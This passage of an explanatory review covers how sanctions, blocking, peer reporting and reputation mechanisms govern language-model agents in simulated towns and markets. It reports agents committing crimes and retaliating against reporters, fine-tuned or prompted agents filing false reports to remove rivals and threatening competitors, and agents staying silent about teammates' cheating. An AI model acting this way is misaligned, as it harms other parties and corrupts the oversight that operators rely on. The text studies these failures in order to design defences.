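The second study added punishment. The researchers changed the energy rules so that fewer agents would starve, and rewarded punching or intimidating someone with Influence, a score that set an agent's pay for work. A victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In the witness condition, the chance of proof matched clearance rates in the Australian state of New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the record condition, the signed entries proved every genuine report.

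Agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. Victims reported 16% of crimes in the witness condition and 4% in the record condition. The third study therefore let agents report from anywhere. The table gives totals over five runs per condition. Each run lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third. Anchor is the agent that committed most of the crimes.

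| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports at the police station only** | | | | | |
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| All crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reports from anywhere** | | | | | |
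| Punishment, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Punishment, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

Anchor had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". In the third study, it committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

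When agents could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92% of reports and the other 8% matched no crime, while witnesses proved only 42%. Four of the five pairs of runs had fewer crimes with the record. But certain proof did not help with the two-thirds of crimes that nobody reported. Reporting was also dangerous, because offenders committed crimes against agents that had reported them in all four punishment conditions, although 25 of the 33 such crimes in one condition came from a single run. Blocking avoids this danger because it does not depend on reports.

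### Was punishment given a fair test?

The sanctions were too small to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. *Guardrails Between Agents* estimates that an act of intimidation earned 80 Influence, while a proven report made the offender lose 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. To make crime unprofitable, the sanction needed to be about 240 with the record and 500 with witnesses.

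The result is similar for Anchor alone, which received 54 sanctions for 233 crimes. If all the sanctions had been for intimidation, as most crimes were, they would have averaged about 49 per crime, well below the gain of 80. The third study therefore cannot show that larger sanctions would have failed.

There is some reason to think they would have, at least for Anchor, which treated being reported as more conflict, something its profile told it to seek. The researchers ran six pairs of runs, with Influence having an effect in only one run of each pair. Crime was lower without the effect in three pairs and higher in the other three. If agents cared little about gaining Influence, they may also have cared little about losing it. Removing Anchor from the town would have stopped its crimes without changing its motives, but the runs were short, so the agents had little time to vote on removal.

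The other nine agents may have responded to enforcement. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. So few victims reported crimes in that study that the sanctions can hardly explain the fall. The prompts may explain it better, because they described how enforcement worked. The prompt in the record condition described a reported crime as "always proven". An operator might similarly deter some sellers just by announcing reliable enforcement, at least until the sellers discover how rarely it happens.

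All this evidence comes from one model and mostly from one offender, whose instructions encouraged the behaviour that the sanctions were supposed to stop. Each condition had only three to five runs, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system of types. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting less likely but does not make the design neutral. In particular, the strict type removed four tools that had no legitimate use in the town, so the studies did not measure the main drawback of blocking, which is that it prevents useful acts.

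The results agree with those of Ng and Shen. In their simulated market, a mediator that made cheating impossible did better than fines or a court.

### When the host cheats

Central enforcement also depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. A market operator that sells its own goods, for example, would gain by excusing its own sellers and fining their competitors.

The fourth study tested this by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had Anchor and three others, and organisations A and B had three agents each. In the central conditions, C ran the filter that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In the shared conditions, each organisation checked every action for itself. An action took effect only if both organisations other than the agent's own accepted it, and a report counted as proven only if both organisations other than the accused's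 found the crime in the record.

When C cheated, it used a fixed program and did not involve its agents. The program let C's agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from C's log and filed a false report against a randomly chosen agent of A or B every four hours. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days each.

| Condition | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|
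| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | none filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, honest | 0 | 88 | none filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host worked as well as the shared record. Under the cheating host, Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 genuine complaints, 15 of them from C's own agents, and the host upheld none.

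As the researchers acknowledge, the rules of each condition determined these outcomes, though not how the agents reacted. The researchers expected A's and B's agents to stop complaining or to strike back. Instead, those agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, attempted about as many crimes against C's agents as they did under the honest host, and never proposed removing any of C's agents. Owners therefore cannot rely on agents like these to notice a corrupt enforcer, and should check its verdicts themselves.

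The shared record also has weaknesses that the study did not test. Since every other organisation had to accept an action, C could have refused legitimate actions by its rivals. In a market with hundreds of sellers, a single malicious or disconnected one could then halt all trade, unless the rule required less than unanimity. The record is also unsuitable for the address rule, because every organisation holds a copy of every entry and would receive any address included in a message.

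### What agent platforms use in late 2026

Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its system for overseeing agents. The large platforms' controls mostly block individual actions. Some restrict an agent after suspicious behaviour, but none of those described here fines an agent.

According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, a gateway between agents and their tools intercepts each request and checks it against the operator's policies before allowing or denying access. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule that permits a refund only if the user is called John and the amount is below $500. A market could write a similar rule to refuse payments for out-of-stock goods if each request included the stock level. *Policy in Amazon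 Bedrock AgentCore*, also by AWS, describes the check as reliable however the agent is implemented, because it runs outside the agent's code.

The gateway refuses any request that no policy permits, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Refusing by default protects against acts that the operator did not foresee, but it also blocks harmless ones that nobody thought to allow. Operators can find such cases in advance with AWS's log-only mode, which records a policy's decisions without enforcing them. The market's operator could use the logs to estimate how many legitimate messages an address filter would stop.

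Microsoft's Agent Control Specification allows checks at eight points, including before and after an agent calls a tool. A policy can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or refer it to someone else. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to people outside the company. The policy checks the recipient's address before the email tool runs and denies the call if the address is external.

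The specification also covers rules that depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may safely post a meeting summary to a chat channel, but not after it has read a confidential document. Each check receives this history from the software that runs the agent, so the policy cannot account for events that the software leaves out. If a check itself fails, the specification is designed to block the action. MaNEA has the opposite default for prohibitions, since it treats a missing report of a leak as compliance.

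Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, offers guardrails that use classifiers to check for risks such as violent content or personal information. They can scan the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final output. For a language model used alone, a guardrail can flag a risk or block it, but for an agent it can only block it. Microsoft warns that the classifiers sometimes stop legitimate content. Guardrails for agents are still in preview and cover only agents built with Foundry's own service.

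In October 2026, Microsoft added controls that are closer to sanctions. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent receives a risk score, which rises when its behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent may first lose the ability to change anything, then need human approval for important actions, and finally be isolated or stopped. Other agents can impose the isolation automatically. These measures work by incapacitation, like removing a seller from the market. But the score can rise even when the agent has broken no stated rule, so the measures are partly a precaution and not purely a punishment.

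Restrictions imposed after detection can come too late. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, quotes a practitioner's proposed test for Foundry, which involves withdrawing an agent's access while a subordinate agent has an action queued, then verifying that nothing unauthorised happens. To pass, the platform must check permission when the action runs, because permission may have lapsed since the action was queued.

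Fines are probably missing from these products because the agents usually work for the organisation that applies the controls. A company that fined its own agent would be paying itself. The company also has more power over that agent than a market has over an outside seller. According to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), administrators can limit which outside addresses an agent may contact if it runs on Microsoft's servers. This limit would close the private channels through which a seller could leak a buyer's address, but only if the seller's agent ran there too. For sellers that run their agents elsewhere, the market's operator would still need a deposit and a fine.

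## Can agents turn the enforcement against each other?

An operator that fines outside sellers needs evidence, and collecting all of it centrally can be too expensive. Suppose the market adds a rule that sellers may only use photographs they have the right to use. If sellers post 100,000 new listings a day and checking one costs 0.50, checking them all costs 50,000 a day. Buyers and rival sellers look at many of these listings anyway, so the operator could ask them to report violations. It would then check only the reported listings.

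This saves money, but it also lets sellers leave the checking to others or report a rival that has done nothing wrong.

### Paying agents to watch each other

Every seller benefits when someone gets a bad listing removed, but only the seller that does the checking bears the cost. Each seller therefore does best by leaving the work to others. Ng and Shen gave this free-rider problem as a reason costly sanctions failed in their simulated market. Fines could pay for the checking, but in an open system an offender may leave without paying and return under another name.

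*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes rewarding agents with tokens for checking instead. An agent needs one token to publish a post and can earn more by checking other agents' posts. If a share b of posts break the rules, a checker receives 1/b tokens for finding a violation and nothing otherwise. For example, when b is 0.2, it receives 5 tokens for one post in five. A check therefore earns one token on average, enough to publish one post.

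In the market, a new listing would go through these steps:

1. The seller pays one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the listing, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the listing complies, it goes online. If not, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker.

The agents pay each other so that the total number of tokens stays constant. If the operator collected and paid out the tokens instead, a run of good or bad luck among checkers would change the total. Nobody would need to volunteer if there were too many tokens, and sellers could not afford to publish if there were too few.

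Alechina and colleagues prove that in a large system of patient agents, there is a threshold k at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its own strategy. If all violations are accidental, agents using this threshold check every post and stop every violation. But a threshold of zero, where nobody checks, is also stable. The operator therefore has to publish the intended strategy and persuade enough agents to follow it.

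Checking everything is worthwhile only if the harm of a violation exceeds (b + α)/b, where a published post is worth 1 to its author and a check uses resources worth α. With b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 1.5.

Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rule on purpose. If agents checked every post, nobody would deliberately publish a bad one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, which would make violations profitable again. The system therefore checks only some posts. Suppose a compliant post is worth 1 to its author and a violating post is worth 1.5 if it gets through. If the system checks a third of posts, a violating post is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 on average, so breaking the rule brings no gain. In general, the share to check is 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the value of a violating post that gets through.

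The designer also chooses a tolerable rate of violations, such as 2%, and pays 1/0.02 = 50 tokens for each violation found. The system checks more often when violations rise above this rate and less often when they fall below it. The designer can set the rate as low as they like, but not to zero.

This scheme resists several kinds of abuse. New agents start with no tokens, so a seller gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and rejoining. Two partners cannot profit by having one publish a violation for the other to find, because the system picks both the checker and the payer at random. Members of a group might approve each other's violations, but in a large market they would rarely check each other, and the system can require two or three checkers to agree. False reports earn nothing because a checker must provide evidence that others can verify almost instantly.

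That last protection depends on the strong assumptions that a check always finds the violation and that the evidence is beyond dispute. The scheme also covers only rules that forbid a single act, so it could handle a stolen photograph but not the duty to ship within three days. Alechina and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and found that the tokens settled close to the predicted distribution after about five rounds per agent. The simulated agents all followed the prescribed strategy, so this does not show that real agents would follow it.

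### When nobody can prove the violation

A checker cannot provide indisputable evidence that a listing is misleading, and it may call a listing misleading because it wants the listing gone. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, address such cases by having a random committee decide by majority. Each member's payment depends on whether it agrees with the committee:

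| Member's vote | Committee accepts the post | Committee rejects the post |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | nothing | member pays 1 token |
| Unacceptable | member pays 1 token | member receives a reward |

If 10% of posts are bad and each member misjudges one post in ten, the reward in a committee of ten is about 9 tokens. A member that rejects every post without reading it gains 9 tokens one time in ten and loses 1 token the other nine times, so it roughly breaks even. A member that reads the posts and votes honestly earns about 0.7 tokens per post.

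This method, called peer prediction, rewards members for agreeing with each other because nobody can observe the right answer directly. But members also agree if they all accept everything or all reject everything. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most agents want the standards upheld.

Random selection also protects the committee from small groups with other aims. If 500 agents volunteer, a group of ten has less than a 1.5% chance of getting two or more members onto a committee of ten. But this protection fails if most volunteers have the same reason to reject a post, as a market's sellers might when they judge a competitor's listing.

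### What happens when rivals can report each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents would use reports against competitors. They built three simulated environments:

| Environment | Number of agents | What each agent does | What it earns | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16 to 64 | advertises a product in posts | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
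| Chatbots | 16 to 64 | answers the same request as an opponent | 1 point if most of 5 simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | 4 to 20 | takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | the fish it catches | a United Nations code for fisheries |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds. The prompts stated the rules and told agents that they could report violations. At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

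Half the agents in each run were "good" and half were "bad". In some runs, the bad agents came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved the three environments or reporting. The good agents in these runs came from the same model, trained further on good advice and secure code instead. In other runs, the researchers used only prompts to make agents bad. One prompt told them to win at all costs, a second also hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove rivals, and a third explicitly told them to remove rivals by reporting them.

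Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each agent had broken a rule. A report counted as false if this judge had not flagged the accused agent.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In marketing and chatbots, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports was also false, and the enforcer removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reported a direct competitor, saying "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only bad agents gave reasons like this, and a few also threatened competitors or asked other agents to file reports. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern. Bad agents filed more false reports after training on 20,000 examples than on 10,000.

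The prompt may have encouraged some of the abuse in the chatbot environment. Agents rarely filed reports in pilot runs, so the researchers told all of them to think about how to improve their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Mentioning the two together might suggest reporting an opponent to get ahead. But the good agents received the same instruction and filed few false reports. The judge also missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a more expensive model identified, so some reports that counted as false were probably accurate.

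### Why fishing was different

In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what each agent gains when another is removed. A fishing agent depends on a lake that others can empty, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report those that take too much. A marketing agent, by contrast, can win more votes when any rival is removed, whether or not that rival obeyed the rules.

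This explanation is plausible, but other differences between the environments may have contributed. Fishing agents could see how much everyone else had caught, which made offenders easy to identify. The judge also flagged more of the sampled agents as offenders in fishing (55%) than in marketing (31%), so even random reports would have been accurate more often in fishing. Offender rates cannot explain the contrast with chatbots, however, where the judge flagged 56%.

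The shared lake also did not stop agents with bad prompts from filing false reports. Even those told only to win at all costs filed many, and the enforcer removed most agents within three rounds. An operator therefore cannot assume that a common interest will keep reports honest. Sellers of similar goods are also more like the marketing agents than the lake agents, because each can gain orders when any competitor leaves.

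### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Remove on report.** The enforcer removes every agent that another agent reports.
- **Check first.** A small language model reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. The enforcer removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. A false report costs the reporter nothing, so it can try again in the next round.
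- **Punish rejected reports.** The enforcer also removes the reporter if the check does not confirm the report. This stops repeated abuse, but it punishes an honest mistake just as severely.
- **Weight by reputation.** Reporters with a poor record have less influence over which agents the enforcer checks.
- **Weight with escalating penalties.** Each additional false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

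Under the fourth mechanism, a reporter with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When it reports a rival, the enforcer adds the new agent's reputation to the rival's suspicion score, and checks the rival once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with one false report and no valid ones has a reputation of 2/4 = 0.5 and needs support from another reporter. After each check, the enforcer updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets the score.

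With this formula, an agent can hide false reports among valid ones. A penalty factor, k, makes this harder by counting each false report k times. (This k is unrelated to the token threshold.) The fifth mechanism goes further and counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. Suppose a seller has filed three valid and three false reports, and k is 3:

| Weights | Weight of the false reports | Reputation | Total valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
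|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6 |
| Asymmetric | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 18 |
| Escalating | 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18 | 5/24 = 0.21 | 36 |

The difference grows with the number of reports. With symmetric weights, a seller that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones and keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. It can include 42 with asymmetric weights and only 9 with escalating weights.

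Escalating weights eventually silence honest reporters too, if the checker makes mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 10 of a seller's 100 accurate reports, the seller's reputation is 92/103 = 0.89 with symmetric weights but 92/258 = 0.36 with escalating ones. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under escalating weights, any constant share of rejected reports drives a reputation towards zero. The proof is meant to show that abusers cannot escape, but it also applies to honest agents whose reports the checker wrongly rejects at a small, constant rate. A run of 15 rounds is too short for this to matter much, but a market that operates for years would need to let old rejections expire.

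### How the mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism in 12 settings, one for each combination of the three environments and four kinds of bad agent. They scored each mechanism by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed over a run with the share of compliant agents it removed. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better.

| Environment | Bad agents | Remove on report | Check first | Punish rejected reports | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
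|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| | told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| | told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| | told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
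| | told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| | told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| | given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing agents as soon as they were reported did worse than chance in five settings. Punishing rejected reports, the most obvious fix for false reporting, gave the best result in five settings, all with prompts that suggested using the system against rivals. But its score of 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbots was the lowest in the table. This mechanism catches bad agents directly when they file many false reports. When they file fewer, a larger share of the reporters it removes are good agents that made a mistake or whose accurate reports the checker rejected.

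Escalating penalties came first in four settings and second in seven, and never scored below 1.77. This makes them the safest choice for an operator that does not know what kind of abuse to expect. The exact ranking is less certain. The main comparison used eight runs per setting, and a later repeat of nine settings used four runs each. In the repeat, the score for escalating penalties rose from 2.76 to 3.40 for fine-tuned marketing agents and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 for chatbots told to win. Several gaps between mechanisms are smaller than these changes.

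The reputation mechanisms were also meant to save money by ignoring reports from unreliable agents. In 8 of the 12 settings, the checker used less text with escalating penalties than when it checked every report. But the cost ranged from 63% to 171% of what checking every report cost, and averaged 99% across the settings. An operator should therefore expect better decisions at about the same cost.

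These scores show which agents the enforcer removed, but not whether agents behaved better. The agents could see who had been removed, but the enforcer did not tell them their own reputations or whether a check had rejected their reports. The reputation mechanisms probably worked more by filtering out false reports than by deterring them. Telling sellers in a market their reputations might deter some false reports, but it would also show them how many more they could make before their reputations fell too low.

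### Fake identities and missing reports

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that every agent in them is either good or bad. Their agents did not try to manipulate the language model that checked reports. The proofs about reputation cover only a single reporter that files a fixed share of false reports, not one that adapts or works with others.

A market's reputation system would also have to handle sellers that change identities or create several. A seller whose reputation has dropped to 0.21 could open a new account and start again at 2/3. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this "whitewashing" and lists it among the standard attacks on reputation systems. If new identities are easy to create, the system has to treat newcomers as untrusted until they have earned a reputation. The market could do this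 by lowering the starting reputation, but then an honest newcomer could not trigger a check alone.

A seller with several accounts can also use them together. Four accounts with reputations of about 0.21 each have a combined reputation of 0.83, which is enough to trigger a check. The checker can still reject the report, but the operator has to pay for the check.

Real systems for AI agents already have this problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per owner. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but 88 matching reports could come from one person. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback in ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents. When the researchers removed the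 ratings that seemed to come from fake identities, many agents had no ratings left.

An operator can make false reports more expensive by requiring a deposit. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes this for reports of collusion. If the system manager accepts the report, the reporter receives a reward. Otherwise, the reporter loses the deposit. The manager accepts a report only if the accused agents' later behaviour fits the accusation.

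The deposit must be large enough that false reports lose money on average, even counting the orders a reporter could take from a rival. Suppose a false report has a 10% chance of success, and success brings a reward of 10 and extra orders worth 200. The deposit must then exceed 0.1 × 210/0.9, or about 23. With a deposit of 24, a cheated buyer who has an 80% chance of success and would gain only the reward still earns 3.2 on average by reporting. But if false reports succeed 30% of the time, the deposit must exceed 90, and the same buyer would lose 10 on average. Deposits therefore help only if the checks are already fairly accurate.

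None of these measures helps when agents see a violation and do not report it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents would mention a teammate's cheating in their final reports. Two Claude models mentioned it in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference (31% compared with 29% overall). In an open market, the number of violations reported could therefore depend on which models the owners use. Agents may also have reason to stay silent, since offenders in *Guardrails Between Agents* committed further crimes against agents that had reported them.

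Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review another, randomly chosen agent every few rounds to stay on the platform. This would produce more reports and make it harder for a seller to single out a rival. They also suggest taking competition into account when weighing a report, so the operator could give less weight to a complaint from a direct competitor than to one from a buyer. Both ideas depend on an honest operator, because a dishonest one can uphold any false report.

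## What is gained and lost compared with agents that reason about norms?

An outside enforcer needs monitors, deposits and safeguards against false reports because it assumes nothing about how the agents work. Norm-aware agents could make some of this unnecessary. A seller that understands the shipping rule can plan for its deadlines and ship order 17 in time to avoid a fine. Whether it does depends on how it weighs the rule against its other goals.

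### How a norm-aware agent decides

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language for agents that make this choice explicitly. An N-2APL program stores the agent's beliefs, goals and adopted plans. When a norm instance begins, the enforcer notifies the agent of what it must do or avoid, any deadline, and the sanction.

The agent adds an obligation to its goals and keeps prohibitions on a separate list. It ranks both by how much it wants to avoid the sanction, not by how much it cares about the norm. The programmer supplies this ranking and an estimate of how long each plan takes. The agent then builds a schedule:

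1. It considers its plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition ranked above it.
3. It adds a plan to the schedule if this plan and all those already scheduled can still meet their deadlines. Otherwise it drops the plan.

Some plans can run in parallel, but others need the agent's full attention and must run one at a time. Suppose a seller has a single packing table and three jobs that need it:

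| Job | Time needed | Deadline | Reason to do it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship order 18 | 3 hours | in 5 hours | avoids a fine of 100 | scheduled first |
| Ship order 17 | 4 hours | in 6 hours | avoids a fine of 60 | dropped, as it would take until hour 7 |
| Repack returned goods | 2 hours | in 9 hours | the seller's own goal | scheduled second |

The seller decides hours in advance to pay the fine for order 17. It also has no plan to ship the order after the deadline, because N-2APL agents abandon an obligation once they can no longer avoid the sanction. The buyer therefore needs a second norm that makes never shipping worse than shipping late, just as it would with a seller that does not reason about norms.

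Whether an N-2APL agent meets its obligations depends partly on how it ranks them against its own goals. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals and meets them all if it has plans that fit the deadlines, while a "selfish" agent ranks its own goals first and may incur every sanction in the system.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alechina and colleagues show that finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. They settle for a weaker standard, under which the agent leaves out a plan only if it cannot meet its deadline, clashes with plans of equal or higher priority, or breaks a prohibition of equal or higher priority. They prove that N-2APL's scheduling method meets this standard in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

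The weaker standard allows some poor choices. If one long job clashes with each of two short jobs and all three have the same priority, the agent may pick the long job alone, even though it could have done both short ones. The ranking also leaves out amounts. Avoiding one fine of 100 takes priority over avoiding any number of fines of 60, so the seller might pay two fines of 60 to avoid one of 100. For the same reason, raising a fine from 60 to 90 has no effect unless it changes the ranking. The deterrence condition, which assumes that agents add up their gains and losses, would not predict this seller's behaviour well.

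The method is fast only under certain restrictions, and scheduling becomes intractable again if prohibitions can have deadlines. The market's address rule ends when the order closes, but an N-2APL seller would have to treat the rule as permanent. The agent also has to know in advance how long each plan will take, and a carriers' strike could easily make those estimates wrong.

### Agents that obey, and agents that judge

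By contrast, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, start with an agent that has already decided to follow the norms. They add a layer on top of its usual decision procedure that removes forbidden actions and inserts required ones. In their example, a rescue robot that has surveyed a room must tell the other searchers before it moves to another. The layer stops the robot from leaving until it has sent the message, but allows any other action. The robot can join a team with different rules without being reprogrammed.

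Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every run complies with the norms, but this is partly because an agent stops when every action open to it would break one. Without an exception for carriers, the market's two rules conflict, so a seller bound by both would stop, and the outside enforcer would fine it for not shipping. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of which norm to break to later work. N-2APL's ranking is one way to make that choice.

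Yan and colleagues let agents also judge and sanction each other. Each agent contains a program that detects violations, using norms and sanction rules written in NPL(s), their language described earlier. The agent then decides on a sanction, based partly on its record of earlier sanctions, and applies it.

One example is a model of a yoghurt plant in which one agent manages a filling station and another controls the station's valve. When bottles contain the wrong amount, the station's agent can correct the valve agent's estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant's agent can stop sending orders to that station.

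These sanctions both fix the fault and punish it, which suits a factory where one company programs every agent. Yan and colleagues do not report how much the sanctions improved filling, and they assume that agents carry out the sanctions they decide on. Competing sellers with the same powers would have the motives to make false accusations that Ye and Steinhardt observed.

### Where each approach does better

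| Issue | Outside enforcer | Agents that reason about norms |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the agent's builder | none required, though fines may make changes worthwhile | must supply plans, time estimates and priorities, and read the operator's norms |
| Before the first violation | can block some acts, but a learner may have to pay fines first | the agent can plan around the rule |
| Conflicting norms | may sanction the agent whatever it does | the agent can choose the lesser sanction, or may stop |
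| Unseen conduct | no effect | the agent may comply, if it cares about more than the sanction |
| New situations | applies the rule as written | the agent can adapt, well or badly |
| Justified disobedience | needs a procedure for waivers or appeals | the agent can choose it and give reasons |
| A stranger's agent | can guarantee which acts the system accepts and which recorded violations it sanctions | no guarantee without access to the agent's code |

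The right-hand column needs qualifying, because Yan and colleagues found in their survey of earlier designs that most norm-aware architectures filter out actions or desires that would break a norm. Their agents therefore cannot disobey, even for a good reason.

Norm awareness also doesn't make an agent comply when its violations would go undetected. An N-2APL agent complies to avoid sanctions, so a programmer who knows that the market cannot detect leaks over private channels can give the address rule a low priority.

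### Chains, penalties or loyalty

An agent that values the norm itself might comply even when it could not be caught. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two machine gunners have to hold off an enemy until reinforcements arrive. If both run, the enemy captures them. If only one runs, he escapes, and the other dies but delays the enemy long enough. If both stay, they may both survive. Each gunner is better off running whatever the other does, but if both run, the result is bad for them and for the army.

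The army could remove the gunners' choice by chaining them to their guns. It could change the consequences of leaving by shooting deserters, which would make staying their only chance of survival. Or it could change what the gunners want by building up so much loyalty and trust that they prefer to stay. Bench-Capon notes that armies typically try to build this loyalty through team building and lessons in military history.

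In the market, the mail server's filter is a chain and the fine is a penalty. A seller that cared about its buyers' privacy would keep an address secret even on a channel that the operator cannot see, and it would not treat the fine as a price. But Bench-Capon models loyalty as one value that the agent weighs against others, such as progress or safety, so a loyal agent may still break a norm. The operator also cannot make another company's program loyal.

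### When the rules cannot tell cases apart

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, make a mathematical case for agents that care about others. Rules are incomplete if they must treat situations the same when those situations call for different actions. For example, careful packing costs a seller 5. It saves a buyer of glassware 20 but does nothing for a buyer of socks. If the market's rules must treat both orders the same, requiring careful packing wastes 5 on the socks, and not requiring it loses a net 15 on the glassware.

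The seller knows which order is which, but if it is selfish, it will never pack carefully without being made to. Huang and colleagues describe a more cooperative agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of everyone,

where λ is the weight it gives to the group. Packing the glassware carefully changes this sum by −5 + 15λ, so the seller will do it if λ is above 1/3. Packing the socks carefully changes the sum by −5 − 5λ, so it will never do that. It makes the right choice in both cases without a rule.

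Huang and colleagues prove that no set of fines, rewards or restrictions can bring selfish agents to the best outcome in every situation if the rules are incomplete in a certain strict sense. But that definition already assumes that every available mechanism leaves some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, so the theorem follows almost immediately. The practical question is how often real rules are this incomplete. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply when contracts can cover everything or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome.

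They also tested five language models on 30 versions each of two games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder setting, each player also made a hidden choice between high and low effort, which contracts could not depend on. The table gives the share of prisoner's dilemma games with hidden effort in which the players reached the best joint outcome.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
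|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often held back effort that the contracts could not detect. In settings where effort was not hidden, selfish agents with enforced contracts came within 16 percentage points of group-minded ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

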